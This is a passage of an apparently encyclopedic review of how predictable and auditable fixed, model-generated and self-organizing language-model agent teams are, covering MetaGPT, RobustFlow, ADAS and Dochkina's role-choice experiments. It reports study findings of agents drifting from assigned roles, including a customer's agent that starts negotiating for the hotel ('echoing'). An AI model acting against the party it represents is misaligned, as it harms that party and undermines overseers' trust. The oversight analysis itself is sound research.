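# Predictability and auditability of self-organizing and fixed-structure AI agent teams

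## Fixed, generated and self-organizing agent teams

An agent team is a group of language-model agents that work together on one task. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it instructions, lets it use tools (for example, to search the web, read files or run code), feeds the results back in and repeats the cycle until the work ends. A single agent can do a lot alone, but since 2023 researchers and companies have often divided larger jobs among several agents.

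In a fixed-structure team, people write the agents' roles and connections before deployment, and the same team handles every task. In a generated team, a model produces the roles, the connections or the code that coordinates the agents, either once for a family of tasks or separately for each task. A self-organizing team is a generated team whose members keep choosing or changing roles and connections while the task runs.

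Who designed a team's structure, and when, partly determines whether a supervisor can predict what the team will do, repeat its work, reconstruct what it did and say who is responsible for it. Weaknesses that all language models share, whatever team they work in, also affect this, and separating the two influences takes some care.

### The parts of a team

A role is an agent's job. In practice, it consists of a paragraph of instructions, such as to test other agents' code and report errors, and the tools needed to follow them. A connection carries one agent's output to another. The orchestrator decides which agent acts next, and it can be an agent or a few lines of ordinary code that work through a list. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create another agent, whom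 to give the work to, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. A person can make all five decisions in advance. If a model designs the team instead, it is called the designer model ("meta-agent" in many papers), and it need not take part in the work afterwards.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *OOPMAS*, write the team for a query *q*, meaning a single request, as a pair:

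S_q = (A_q, W_q)

A_q is the set of agents. W_q is the workflow, an executable program that calls those agents, passes results between them and puts together an answer. Each agent is in turn a bundle of four things:

a_i = (p_i, T_i, m_i, s_i)

Here p_i is the role prompt, T_i is the set of tools, and m_i is the underlying model and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The agent's state, s_i, consists of its conversation so far and any intermediate results.

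This notation helps identify what an overseer might worry about. The tools T_i limit what an agent can do to the outside world, whatever the prompt contains. Changing the model m_i while keeping the prompt produces a different agent, so a team can change while its organization chart stays the same. The state s_i grows with every message, even in a team whose structure never changes.

A fixed-structure team uses the same pair (A, W) for every request, so the subscript *q* is unnecessary. The subscript is not enough for a team that changes as it works, because its agents may change before the task is finished. Zhang therefore gives the set of agents a time index and adds two actions, spawn and despawn, that an orchestrator uses to enlarge or shrink the set during the run.

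A design also differs from any single run of it. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 77 works, distinguishes the reusable template, the realized graph (the structure used in one particular run) and the trace (the sequence of states, actions, observations and costs that the run produced). In a pipeline of planner, retriever, executor and checker, the template is the pipeline's definition. The realized graph is the part that one question passes through, perhaps without an optional branch, and the trace consists of the searches, code runs, verdicts and retries. Someone who has read the template of a fixed-structure team knows most of the realized graph before the run. If a designer model writes a team for each request, the reusable part may be only a list of permitted building blocks or the designer model itself, so nobody can inspect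 the team's design before the request arrives.

### MetaGPT and ChatDev

The standard example of a fixed-structure team dates from 2023, which makes it history in this field. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, built a simulated software company out of five agents and had them follow a standard operating procedure, the written routine by which a human company hands work from one department to the next. The user types a short request. In one of their worked examples it is for a small desktop program that shows the colour values of whatever lies under the cursor. The work then goes through five roles:

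1. The Product Manager turns the request into a requirements document, with product goals, "user stories" (short statements of what a user wants to do), a comparison with competing products and a pool of requirements.
2. The Architect reads that document and writes a system design. For the colour program it picked a standard Python library for the windows and buttons and named the files to write. It also draws up the interfaces between parts of the program and the order in which they call one another.
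3. The Project Manager breaks the design into a task list, with each code file as a separate task.
4. The Engineer writes the files, runs the code and debugs it against the requirements and the design, with at most three retries.
5. The QA Engineer writes unit tests and reviews the code for bugs.

The agents communicate through documents rather than chat. Each agent publishes its document to a shared message pool, in a format that people set for its role, and subscribes to the documents its role needs. An agent starts only when everything it depends on has arrived, so the subscriptions determine the order of work. A person can work out that order from the code before the first run.

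*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes a re-run of the original 2023 code that shows how much is set in advance. The five agents have fixed names (Alice, Bob, Eve, Alex and Edward). The single Engineer writes one file per action. The tester gets up to five rounds, and the whole team gets 40. An overseer could write all of this down before seeing the task. The re-run also revealed a problem. Each role works from the previous role's document instead of the shared task environment, so files ended up where the Architect's early design put them, which was not always where the task required.

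People fixed the company's five roles and their order, but the Architect decides how many files the product will have and what goes in them. Hong and colleagues also tried a slightly less fixed version, in which each agent reviews feedback from earlier projects before starting a new one and rewrites the constraints in its own prompt. This changes p_i, but the roles and their order stay the same.

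They also made strong claims about oversight. They write that people can start, observe and stop the team, and that the screen and logs show the agents' exchanges as they happen. Yet the same appendix lists interrupting a running agent, or restarting one from a chosen point, as a key challenge for users, so a design that anyone can read did not by itself give people good control over the run.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fixes the sequence of conversations between agents. Its "chat chain" runs through design, coding and testing in that order, and splits coding and testing into smaller subtasks. In each subtask, an instructor agent and an assistant agent talk until they agree on a solution, up to a limit on the conversation's length. Only the solution goes forward to the next phase. Qian and colleagues say that the chain offers a "transparent view" of the whole process because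 a person can examine each intermediate solution, though that person might still miss its faults.

MetaGPT and ChatDev each did better in the comparison run by its own developers. Hong and colleagues scored MetaGPT's programs at 3.75 out of 4 for how well they ran, and ChatDev's at 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88 percent of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41 percent of MetaGPT's. The two groups used different tasks and scores, so I would not choose a team structure based on either comparison.

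### Who chose the structure, and when it stops changing

The terms "fixed" and "dynamic" conflate two distinctions: whether a person or a model chose the team's structure, and whether that structure stops changing before deployment, before each task, or only when the task ends.

Yue and colleagues sort the literature by timing alone. They class a method as static if its structure is final before deployment, and as dynamic if part of the structure is determined during use. This is sensible for a survey of optimization methods, but oversight also depends on how the structure was designed. Their static group includes both pipelines that a programmer laid out by hand and designs found by automatic search. An overseer can ask the programmer why a given role exists, but there may be nobody to ask about a design found by search, even though anyone can read it.

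Among model-made designs, *RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes those produced by task-level methods, which create one workflow for a whole family of tasks, such as school mathematics problems. Examples are ADAS, in which a designer model programs whole agent systems, and AFlow, which searches over arrangements of ready-made steps. The search happens once. If the operators save the selected workflow and reuse it unchanged, the design is frozen and as stable as one written by people.

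Query-level methods, such as ScoreFlow and FlowReasoner, produce a new workflow for each request. In another such system, built by Cheng and colleagues, a designer model first writes a pool of specialist agents as Python code. A check then compares the pool with the request and adds specialists if a skill is missing, up to a limit of seven agents in their experiments. Next, the designer model writes a main program that calls the agents. An automatic check rejects programs that do not parse or never call an agent. If the program that runs scores poorly, the designer model diagnoses the failure and rewrites the program, over several rounds. A complete design therefore exists before each execution, but the design that produces the final answer may differ from the first one a person would have seen.

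In other systems, the team's structure can change during a run. Yue and colleagues put AOrchestra and Aime in this group because each has a controller that creates new agents while the team is working. Zhang considers Kimi Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the best-documented commercial case. Moonshot used reinforcement learning (rewarding good outcomes) to train the orchestrator of its K2.5 model to decide when to create agents, so the model, rather than an engineer, determines the team's size. Moonshot reported up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. Nobody has independently reproduced the training.

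An orchestrator of this sort still makes the decisions centrally. In other teams, the members can make them. In the experiment in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), for example, agents take turns in a set order, and each picks its own role or sits out.

People can also put together a new team for a given task, without a model designing the team. Hong and colleagues describe a platform called AgentStore where users collect several agents for one larger project.

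| | Structure final before deployment | Structure final before each task | Structure open until the task ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person chose it** | MetaGPT, ChatDev | A user who picks agents for one project | A human supervisor who adds or removes agents mid-run |
| **A model chose it** | ADAS, AFlow | ScoreFlow, FlowReasoner, OOPMAS | AOrchestra, Aime, Kimi Agent Swarm, agents that pick their own roles |

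The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. A rule such as "if the search fails, retry once" makes runs differ, but the team is still fixed because somebody wrote the branch in advance. MaAS is harder to place. Its search produces a large network of possible teams, from which the system draws one for each request. Xu and colleagues classify it as task-level, while Yue and colleagues group it with methods that generate a structure before each run. Both classifications are understandable. Cheng and colleagues list FlowReasoner under both headings.

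The difficulty arises partly because a team's members A and its workflow W can have different authors. FlowReasoner, for example, writes a new workflow for each request but draws the agents from a set that people supplied. Asking both questions separately about A and W is usually clearer.

### One task, three teams

An invented example, which later sections also use, illustrates the differences. A company runs a web application with 40 route files. Each file holds the code that answers requests to one group of addresses, such as the pages for invoices. Some of the files lack a login check, so anyone who knows the address can read the page. The team has to find and add the missing checks, but it must leave the login page open because users need to reach it before they can log in.

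Suppose first that the company's engineers have written a fixed team of three roles. A Scanner reads all 40 files and lists those without a check. A Fixer, the only agent with permission to edit, adds the missing check to each listed file. A Reviewer runs the tests and sends failed repairs back, at most three times. In the notation above, A = {Scanner, Fixer, Reviewer}, and W is the path from Scanner to Fixer to Reviewer with one loop. Next month the same three agents will go through a different application in the same order.

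Now suppose an engineer types the request and a designer model writes a script for it. The script starts 40 reading agents at once, one for each file. It starts one repairing agent for each file that a reader flags, then gives each repair to two checking agents and accepts it if both approve. If the readers flag *n* files, the team has 40 + *n* + 2*n* agents, or 76 when *n* is 12. The engineer cannot know the number before the readers finish, but can see from the script that it will never exceed 160. The same request may produce a different script tomorrow, unless the engineer saves this one and reuses it as a frozen design.

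In the last version, the engineer starts eight agents with a shared message board and permission to read and edit, but assigns no roles. The agents act in a set order, and each reads what the others have posted before choosing what to do. One decides to list the routes, and another takes on the administrator pages. A later one notices that all requests pass through one shared piece of code and decides to add a single login check there, which makes most of the repairs in the 40 files unnecessary. The next agent finds nothing useful left to do and sits out. This may well be the best repair of the three, but nobody could have found it in the plan beforehand, because the plan consisted only of eight agents, a speaking order and a set of permissions.

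All three teams can mishandle the login page. The fixed team's Scanner can flag it by mistake, and so can one of the 40 readers. The self-organizing agent that put a check in front of every request has probably locked everybody out, unless it made an exception for the login page. Agents misjudge files because language models do, and this would happen under any team structure. The team's structure affects how far a mistake spreads, which agents can stop it and how easily a person can find it afterwards.

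### What an overseer would ask

Predictability is how much an overseer can correctly say about a team's structure, behaviour or result before it runs. An overseer might ask how many agents there will be, which of them can edit files, and what they will do. A team can be predictable in one respect but not another. The engineers know the exact structure of their three-role team but cannot say what it will do with the login page.

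Reproducibility is how closely repeated runs of the same task agree in structure, actions and result. For a task that repairs 40 files, it is how closely the team, steps and repairs match when the task is run again on the same files. Results vary somewhat even when a single model works without a team. Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4 alone the same 164 programming problems five times under the same settings, and the share it solved ranged from 70.7 to 73.8 percent.

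An agent team is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct what the agents did, check it against policy and attribute it. Auditing means carrying out that reconstruction. For example, an auditor might need to find out which agent edited file 23, on whose instruction, and whether it had permission. *Auditable Agents* (2026) divides auditability into five dimensions. Roughly, they are whether an investigator can recover the actions, whether the evidence covers the agent's whole lifecycle, whether one can check it against the rules, whether it links actions to those responsible, and whether anyone could have tampered with it.

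Accountability is the state in which people can determine whether the team complied with the rules and can identify a responsible person or body. *Auditable Agents* argues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, but auditability does not guarantee accountability. If file 31 goes live without a login check, a complete log of what the 76 agents did will not by itself establish whether the engineer who typed the request, the company that employs the engineer or the maker of the designer model is responsible. Hong and colleagues assign responsibility for MetaGPT's outcomes to the human engineers who use it.

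A team can have one of these properties without the other. If the engineers switch off logging, their three-role team stays as predictable as before but becomes nearly impossible to audit. The eight self-organizing agents would be hard to predict but fairly easy to audit if every message and edit were recorded in a log that none of them could alter.

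## Predicting what the team will be

Before a team starts work, an overseer can try to predict its structure, its behaviour or its result. The structure consists of the agents, their tools and the connections between them. Behaviour is what the agents do during the run, such as the messages they send and the files they edit. The result is what the team hands back, including how good it is. In the example of the web application with 40 route files, the engineer who reads the generated script knows that the team can have at most 160 agents. Knowing this about the structure isn't enough to predict which files the agents will edit or whether users will still be able to log in afterwards.

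An overseer can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. With the three-role team, the engineers know the structure but are uncertain how the team will handle the login page. If they took away the eight self-organizing agents' permission to edit, they could be confident that no agent would change a file. They still wouldn't know which roles the agents would pick, or whether the agents' list of unprotected pages would be complete.

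Experiments with personas, which are short character descriptions in an agent's prompt, come close to the remaining case, where the result is predictable but the team's make-up is not. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) drew ten personas for each team from a library of 20 and found no evidence that the particular selection affected performance. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reported average creativity scores of 0.267 for GPT-4.1 teams whose agents had different personas and 0.269 for those with no personas. An overseer could have forecast those averages about as well without knowing which personas were on the team. The averages can hide a change, though, because ideas became less novel and more useful when all the agents shared one persona.

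The precision of a prediction also matters. "At most 160 agents" is a bound, and "nine repairs in ten will pass the tests" is an average over many runs. The average helps a company decide whether to deploy the team, but it is much less useful to an engineer who has to approve a single run.

Some of the literature uses "predictability" more narrowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), it means that a system can recognize when it is likely to fail, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly concerns whether the system is correct when it is confident. A team with that property might warn the engineer that its login repair is doubtful, but the engineer would still not know beforehand which agents would attempt it.

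### Agents that choose their own roles

Dochkina's preprint of March 2026 has the most data on what self-organizing teams turn into. It covers more than 25,000 task runs with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-4.1-mini, in teams of 4 to 256 agents. Dochkina varied the coordination protocol, the rule that determines who acts when and what each agent can see. She tried eight protocols, of which four are the main ones:

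- **Coordinator:** one agent makes a plan and assigns the others their roles.
- **Sequential:** the agents act in a fixed order. Each one sees what the earlier agents have produced for this task, then picks a role or sits out.
- **Broadcast:** the agents announce what they intend to do, and may change their minds between rounds.
- **Shared:** the agents have almost complete autonomy and draw on a common record of how earlier tasks went.

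The tasks were synthetic and came in four levels of difficulty, with multi-phase projects at the third level and adversarial tasks at the fourth. GPT-4o graded the work in the earlier experiments and GPT-5.4 in the later ones, using criteria such as completeness and whether someone could act on the answer. In the pilot, Sequential scored 0.724 and Shared 0.503. With 16 agents on multi-phase tasks, Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767, which is the 14 percent advantage in the paper's abstract.

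For an overseer, the role names are more striking than the scores, because nobody could have listed them in advance. Teams of eight agents produced 5,006 different role names. In one set of ten tasks, 16 Claude agents had at most 160 chances to pick a role and came up with 115 different ones. In teams of 64 agents, 54 percent of the names occurred only once. Knowing what an agent had called itself on one task would have been little help in predicting its name on the next.

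The teams as a whole varied much less. Dochkina found that hierarchy depth, the longest chain of agents that depend on one another, rose only from 1.0 with four agents to 2.0 with 64. Depth also rose slightly with task difficulty, from 1.22 at the easiest level to 1.56 at the hardest. The number of distinct role names was almost the same with 64 agents (5,010) as with eight. Going from 64 agents to 256 made no detectable difference to quality, although it cost 4.6 times as much. So someone could usually have predicted that a team would be flat, with no more than about two layers, but could only have guessed whether, for example, the fifth agent would review security.

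The rate at which agents sat out is harder to forecast because it depended on the model. Claude agents abstained 8.6 percent of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8 percent. The paper is also somewhat inconsistent about abstention. Its text says that 38 of the 60 non-contributing agents in one experiment, or 63 percent, chose to withdraw, but the caption of the matching figure gives 38 percent. It also says weaker models abstain too much, although GLM-5, its example of a weaker model, hardly abstained.

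The roles may be fluid largely because the agents have no history. In a separate group of experiments, agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks according to their competence. Dochkina's index of role stability rose from 0.750 with four agents to 0.906 with 64 in those experiments. It was close to zero when agents chose their roles afresh for each task. A self-organizing team can therefore have fairly predictable roles if its members carry something over from one task to the next.

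The 5,006 names also overstate how varied the work was. In the route-file example, a "Security Auditor", an "Access Control Reviewer" and a "Login Check Specialist" count as three roles even if all of them read the same files and look for the same omission. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) ignored names and compared what agents wrote. It converted each of *n* outputs into a list of numbers z (an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together) and averaged the similarity over all pairs:

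ρ = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (z_i · z_j), summed over all pairs i < j

Average overlap rose as teams grew, so additional agents increasingly repeated what others had already written. Mixed teams overlapped less than uniform ones, but their overlap also rose with size. These were not Dochkina's teams, and only the same measurement on her logs could show how many distinct jobs her agents' role names represent. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues complain in slides for the NeurIPS conference that research on such teams lacks a proper definition of "emergent behaviour". The same complaint could be made about a count of self-chosen job titles, since a model that has to name its role each time can easily produce a new name for the same work.

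### What the 14 percent gain compares

Dochkina concludes that people should give agents "a mission, a protocol, and a capable model" and leave out pre-assigned roles. The 14 percent figure cannot support leaving out roles written by people, because no team in the comparison had them. In the Coordinator protocol, a model assigns the roles. The figure suggests that teams do better when each agent sees the work so far and then chooses its role than when one agent plans for all of them.

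A smaller experiment with eight agents did compare free choice with fixed roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 both scored 0.574 with fixed roles. With free choice, Claude's score rose 3.5 percent to 0.594, while GLM-5's fell 9.6 percent to 0.519. Dochkina attributes the difference to a capability threshold, above which models can judge their own competence and follow the protocol, and below which they do better with a rigid structure. That is plausible, but two models are too few to locate a threshold. *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by contrast, finds the largest benefits with weak models. Its agents reorganize their connections rather than their roles, so both findings may be right.

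A gain of 3.5 percent is also small enough that the experiment needs repeating. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured how far apart two teams can score when their set-ups are practically the same. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks, at a stage where the coordination features under test were inactive. Across two rounds, the gaps ranged from −3 to +18 percentage points. The 18-point gap looked statistically significant in the first round but disappeared in the second. These figures come from one model and one pass-or-fail benchmark, so they can't be used as a margin of error for Dochkina's graded scores. The 14 percent gain is better supported, since she found a significant advantage over Coordinator with three models.

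The scores may not measure what a customer would call quality. Dochkina, the preprint's only author, warns that language-model judges may favour wordy answers, and lists a comparison with human graders and a trial on real business tasks as future work. She also treats a 44 percent gap between two protocols' scores as if the choice of protocol "explains 44%" of the variation in quality, which is a different statistical quantity.

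Self-organizing teams look worse when they are compared with their own best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) made this comparison and found that the teams fell short by between 6.3 and 41.1 percent, even when they were told who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, especially in larger teams, although compromising also made it harder for a hostile member to mislead them. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a team with a very good agent will perform as well as that agent.

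Dochkina also proposes governing self-organizing teams through three rings of control. Humans alone control the innermost ring, which contains the mission, the values and the agents' right to sit out. The middle ring covers metrics, governance and auditing, where the system proposes changes and humans approve them. In the outer ring, the system sets its own coordination parameters, batch sizes and thresholds, and tests alternatives against each other.

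Nobody has yet tried this scheme on a working system, and her own results suggest a problem with it. Among capable models, the choice of protocol affected quality more than the choice of model, and she credits Sequential's success to one simple rule that people imposed, the fixed order of turns. If the outer ring, which she calls "protocols", includes the order of turns, humans would give up control of the setting that mattered most in the experiment. The scheme would also make the team little easier to predict, because nobody can tell from a mission statement which agent will edit the files.

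### The same request in different words

When a designer model creates a team for each request, an overseer trying to predict the team has to account for how the request is worded. If "add the missing login checks" and "make sure no page is reachable without logging in" lead to different teams, knowing last week's team is of limited use. Xu and colleagues tested this in their work on RobustFlow. They wrote five variants of each of 1,255 tasks in programming, mathematics and question answering, which gave 7,530 requests including the originals. One variant was a paraphrase, one added compatible requirements, and three contained random word changes of increasing severity that left the critical parts alone. Five of the researchers spent two months checking that the variants kept the original task.

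They then compared the workflow from each variant with the workflow from the original request. A program first pairs up steps whose descriptions have similar meanings. The node-chain score measures how many of the paired steps come in the same order. If *l* is the largest number of steps that keep their order, and the original and new workflows have |V_G| and |V_P| steps, then:

P = l / |V_P|

R = l / |V_G|

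F_node = 2PR / (P + R)

A second score, F_graph, applies the same formula to dependencies, which are pairs of steps where one leads to the other, directly or through other steps. It counts how many of these pairs occur in both workflows. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two workflows match.

Suppose the original request for the login repairs produces four steps in a row (read, repair, test, review), and a rewording produces only the first three. All three steps match and keep their order, so P = 3/3, R = 3/4 and F_node is about 0.86. The original has six pairs of dependent steps and the shorter workflow keeps three, so F_graph is about 0.67. Dropping the reading step instead of the review would give the same scores. An overseer would presumably care which step was missing, so a high average score doesn't guarantee that the important safeguards survive a rewording.

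Xu and colleagues report these averages of the two scores for the task-level AFlow, the query-level ScoreFlow and their own system, RobustFlow:

| Request | AFlow | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Added requirements | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Light word changes | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Moderate word changes | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
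| Heavy word changes | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

(Some of these averages differ by up to about 0.05 from the mean of the individual scores in the same table, which does not change the pattern.)

In the first row, ScoreFlow reached only 0.81 even though the request did not change and Xu and colleagues had set the temperature to zero. Paraphrasing lowered the score by another 0.08. Most of the inconsistency was present without any rewording, so a company could not remove it by making its engineers use a standard request form.

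The result for added requirements is less bad than it looks, because a new requirement can justify a different workflow. Xu and colleagues think that AFlow recovers under heavy word changes because it falls back on a generic workflow when the request becomes hard to read. That recovery is not very reassuring, since a designer model that ignored requests altogether would get a perfect score on this test.

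AFlow's low scores also depend on running its search again for each request. Rewording a request cannot change a frozen design.

RobustFlow gets its higher scores through training. It first trains a model to give the same workflow for all six wordings of a task. The model then writes several candidate workflows for each wording, and RobustFlow picks the one that performs best, preferring the more common structure when candidates perform about equally. Further training pushes the model towards the chosen workflow for every wording. The training also helped with deliberately awkward paraphrases of a kind it had not included, on which RobustFlow scored 0.79 and ScoreFlow 0.25.

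RobustFlow's consistency came with lower task performance. Its average score was 87.79, 6.92 points below FlowReasoner, the best system in the comparison. On a set of short Python problems, Xu and colleagues also replaced the consistency training with training on task scores alone. The share of problems solved rose from 81.90 to 86.82 percent, while the two similarity scores fell from 0.88 to 0.49 and from 0.85 to 0.53. Developers who optimize a designer model only for results may therefore unintentionally make its teams harder to predict.

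### A trained orchestrator on larger tasks

An overseer might accept a recognizable pattern instead of requiring the same workflow every time. In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator that designs the whole team at once, before any agent starts. It calls one function to create agents and another to connect them, and a program with fixed rules turns these calls into a running team. During training, the orchestrator received a reward of 1 if the team's answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so it was not rewarded for following a consistent pattern.

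Ke and colleagues tested it on artificial problems, mostly arithmetic, where they could control how the parts depended on each other. As problems of one type grew, the orchestrator created more agents but largely kept the same arrangement, except when agents had to carry intermediate answers forward. In those problems, the number and order of agents varied much more. Long chains of reasoning, and problems that combined many earlier results, usually led to a sequence of parsing, solving, verifying and answering. Independent subproblems led to about as many agents as subproblems, working side by side.

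The teams also followed recognizable patterns on two public benchmarks. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different articles, the orchestrator often used one search agent and one answering agent. For the harder research questions in BrowseComp+, it typically started three or four searches in parallel and had another agent combine the findings. Someone who knew the type of question could have predicted the team fairly well. This evidence is less precise than RobustFlow's, because Ke and colleagues judged similarity by the number of agents and the length and width of the arrangement, without comparing workflows step by step.

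The pattern also depended on the model behind the orchestrator. With a small instruction-following model, teams of three agents became the most common. With a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, the orchestrator increasingly created a single agent, often after trying to solve the problem itself. In one example, it worked out a wrong answer, then passed the whole problem to one agent, which also got it wrong. A company that upgrades its orchestrator would have to learn the new one's patterns again.

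People can still set a firm limit on team size, as with the MAS-Orchestra setting that allows at most one sub-agent, whatever the task. But knowing the structure was not enough to predict the result. When Ke and colleagues kept the trained orchestrator and made the sub-agents reason for longer, accuracy did not improve, because the agents more often reached their limit on text length.

### Do fixed roles make behaviour predictable?

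These findings seem to favour fixed-structure teams, since nobody has to guess their roles. The argument from fixed roles to predictable behaviour needs several premises, however:

1. People write the roles before deployment, and the roles stay the same.
2. Once the roles are fixed, so is the way the agents work together.
3. Each agent behaves according to its role.
4. If every agent behaves according to its role, an overseer can work out what the team will do.

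The first premise is true by definition if "role" means the written instructions. It does not cover the agent's underlying model, which a provider may replace.

Fixing a team's roles does not, in general, fix how its agents work together. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that separates the organization (the roles, the model for each role and the style of coordination) from the collaboration protocol, so either can change without the other. A router can even choose a different protocol for each task while the organization stays fixed. For example, the Scanner, Fixer and Reviewer could work one after another on one task and debate each repair together on the next, with the same job descriptions. MetaGPT's order of work is predictable because people also fixed which documents each role waits for.

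The third premise causes most of the trouble. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) gave agents clear roles and had them talk to each other in more than 2,500 conversations. In one setting, a customer's agent tried to book a good hotel room within a budget, and a hotel's agent tried to earn as much as possible. Sometimes the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The researchers call this echoing, and its frequency ranged from 5 to 70 percent depending on the model and the setting.

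More careful instructions reduced echoing but did not stop it, even when they specified that the agent represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Models trained to reason before answering echoed in 32.8 percent of conversations, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Echoing usually began after seven or more turns, so a short test could easily miss it. Checking whether the transaction was completed would not have revealed echoing either, because the researchers looked for it only in conversations that ended in a completed transaction, about 93 percent of the total.

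Another language model detected the departures from role. It agreed with human reviewers in 91.1 percent of a sample of 150 conversations, which is good but leaves some room for error. A more serious limit is that these agents had private information and partly opposed interests. Shekkizhar and colleagues distinguish them from teams that share a goal, so there is no reason to expect the same rates in MetaGPT. Still, the experiment shows that an agent with a written role does not always keep to it.

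Details outside the role description can also matter. *SPASM* (2026) found substantial echoing across models when a program simply joined the earlier messages together before passing them to the next agent. Display names can also affect behaviour, though an engineer reviewing a team's design would probably overlook them. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), agents without assigned roles behaved quite differently from one another when they saw labels such as "Agent-A", but more alike when they saw the models' real names, with average similarity rising from 0.56 to 0.77.

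Even if every agent kept to its role, the fourth premise would be too strong. "Add the missing check to each listed file" leaves the Fixer many ways to write the check, some of which may break other pages. The Reviewer's response then depends on what the Fixer wrote. An overseer who reads the two job descriptions can roughly predict the form of this exchange, but not what the agents will write.

A fixed team's behaviour is more predictable mostly because of the code and permissions around its roles. Shekkizhar and colleagues cut echoing to 9 percent by requiring agents to reply in a structured format, which reduced it more than better role descriptions had. In the three-role team, the Scanner has no permission to edit, so it cannot change a file even if it starts to talk like the Fixer. The loop ends after three failed repairs, even if the Reviewer has not approved the result. Engineers can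 put the same limits on a generated team if something outside the designer model's control enforces them. If the limits exist only in the script that the designer model writes, engineers have to check each new script for them.

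## Reading a generated design before it runs

When a designer model writes a team's limits into the script it generates, someone has to read that script to learn the limits. How much a reader can learn depends on whether the model wrote the design as prose, code or a graph, and on how much the model left undecided until the run.

### Prose, code and graphs

Suppose the designer model for the login repairs describes its plan in prose: read every route file, repair the ones without a login check, and review each repair. Any manager could understand this plan and object to it. But the plan doesn't specify how many agents review a repair or what happens if they disagree, and nothing forces the team to follow it.

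A design written as code is unambiguous because the computer executes it as written, but the reader has to work out from loops and conditions which agent passes what to whom. *MermaidFlow* (2025) makes this criticism of ADAS, AFlow and ScoreFlow, which generate a team directly as a program or a nested data structure and so mix the plan with the details of carrying it out. In MermaidFlow, the designer model writes a graph in Mermaid, a text language for diagrams, with a box for each agent and a labelled arrow for each handover. A reviewer could quickly see from the graph whether a repair can reach the finished product without going through the checkers.

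Graphs also hide details of a design. One box can stand for 40 agents, and a tidy diagram can contain bad prompts. MermaidFlow translates the graph into Python before anything runs, so a person who approves only the diagram is relying on that translation to be accurate.

No design, whatever its form, can include what the team will only learn during the run, such as which files the readers will flag or what a tool will return. If the design passes one agent's findings to the next, the later agent's full instructions are also unknown beforehand. A design written as code has the advantage of showing exactly where these unknowns enter.

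### How ADAS designs agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, made the case for code. They gave a designer model a framework of fewer than 100 lines with basic functions, such as one for calling a language model. The designer then has to write only a single Python function, which takes a task and returns an answer. In principle, this function can contain any combination of prompts, tools and agents. The search works as follows:

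1. The researchers can start an archive with known designs, such as step-by-step reasoning or a debate between models.
2. The designer model reads the archive, describes a new idea in words and writes the code for it. It then reviews its own design twice to make sure that the idea is new.
3. A program runs the new design on validation problems and scores it. If the code fails, the designer revises it, up to five times.
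4. The design and its score go into the archive, and the designer starts again from the larger archive until it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on ARC, a set of puzzles that involve working out the rule that turns one grid into another. GPT-4 wrote the designs and GPT-3.5 carried them out. In the third round, GPT-4 produced a team that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best. Three ideas about feedback appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, including experts that judge particular traits and a simulation of human feedback. The best design combined all three. A reviewer can therefore use the archive to trace where a design's parts came from, which the finished program alone doesn't show.

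Hu and colleagues argue that because code is often readable, the designs are easier to interpret and debug, which improves safety. But their search maximizes task performance and does not favor code that people can follow, so readability is only a by-product.

In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) studied mainly the performance and cost of the same kind of search. They were less hopeful about oversight, warning that such systems are "difficult to audit or control prior to deployment within automated design loops". They didn't measure this difficulty, so their warning is about as well supported as Hu and colleagues' claim.

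The two statements are compatible because they concern different moments. Once the search has ended, an engineer can spend a week reading the winning program before deploying it. During the search, the computer has to run each candidate to score it. With 25 rounds and up to five revisions in each, it could run as many as 150 versions of the code before anybody has read one. Readable code helps with the review after the search but does almost nothing during the search itself, when people have to rely on limits around the program, such as an isolated computer without access to anything valuable.

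### Claude Code's dynamic workflows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets ordinary users read a generated design before it runs. According to its documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude writes a JavaScript program for the user's task, and a separate runtime runs it in the background.

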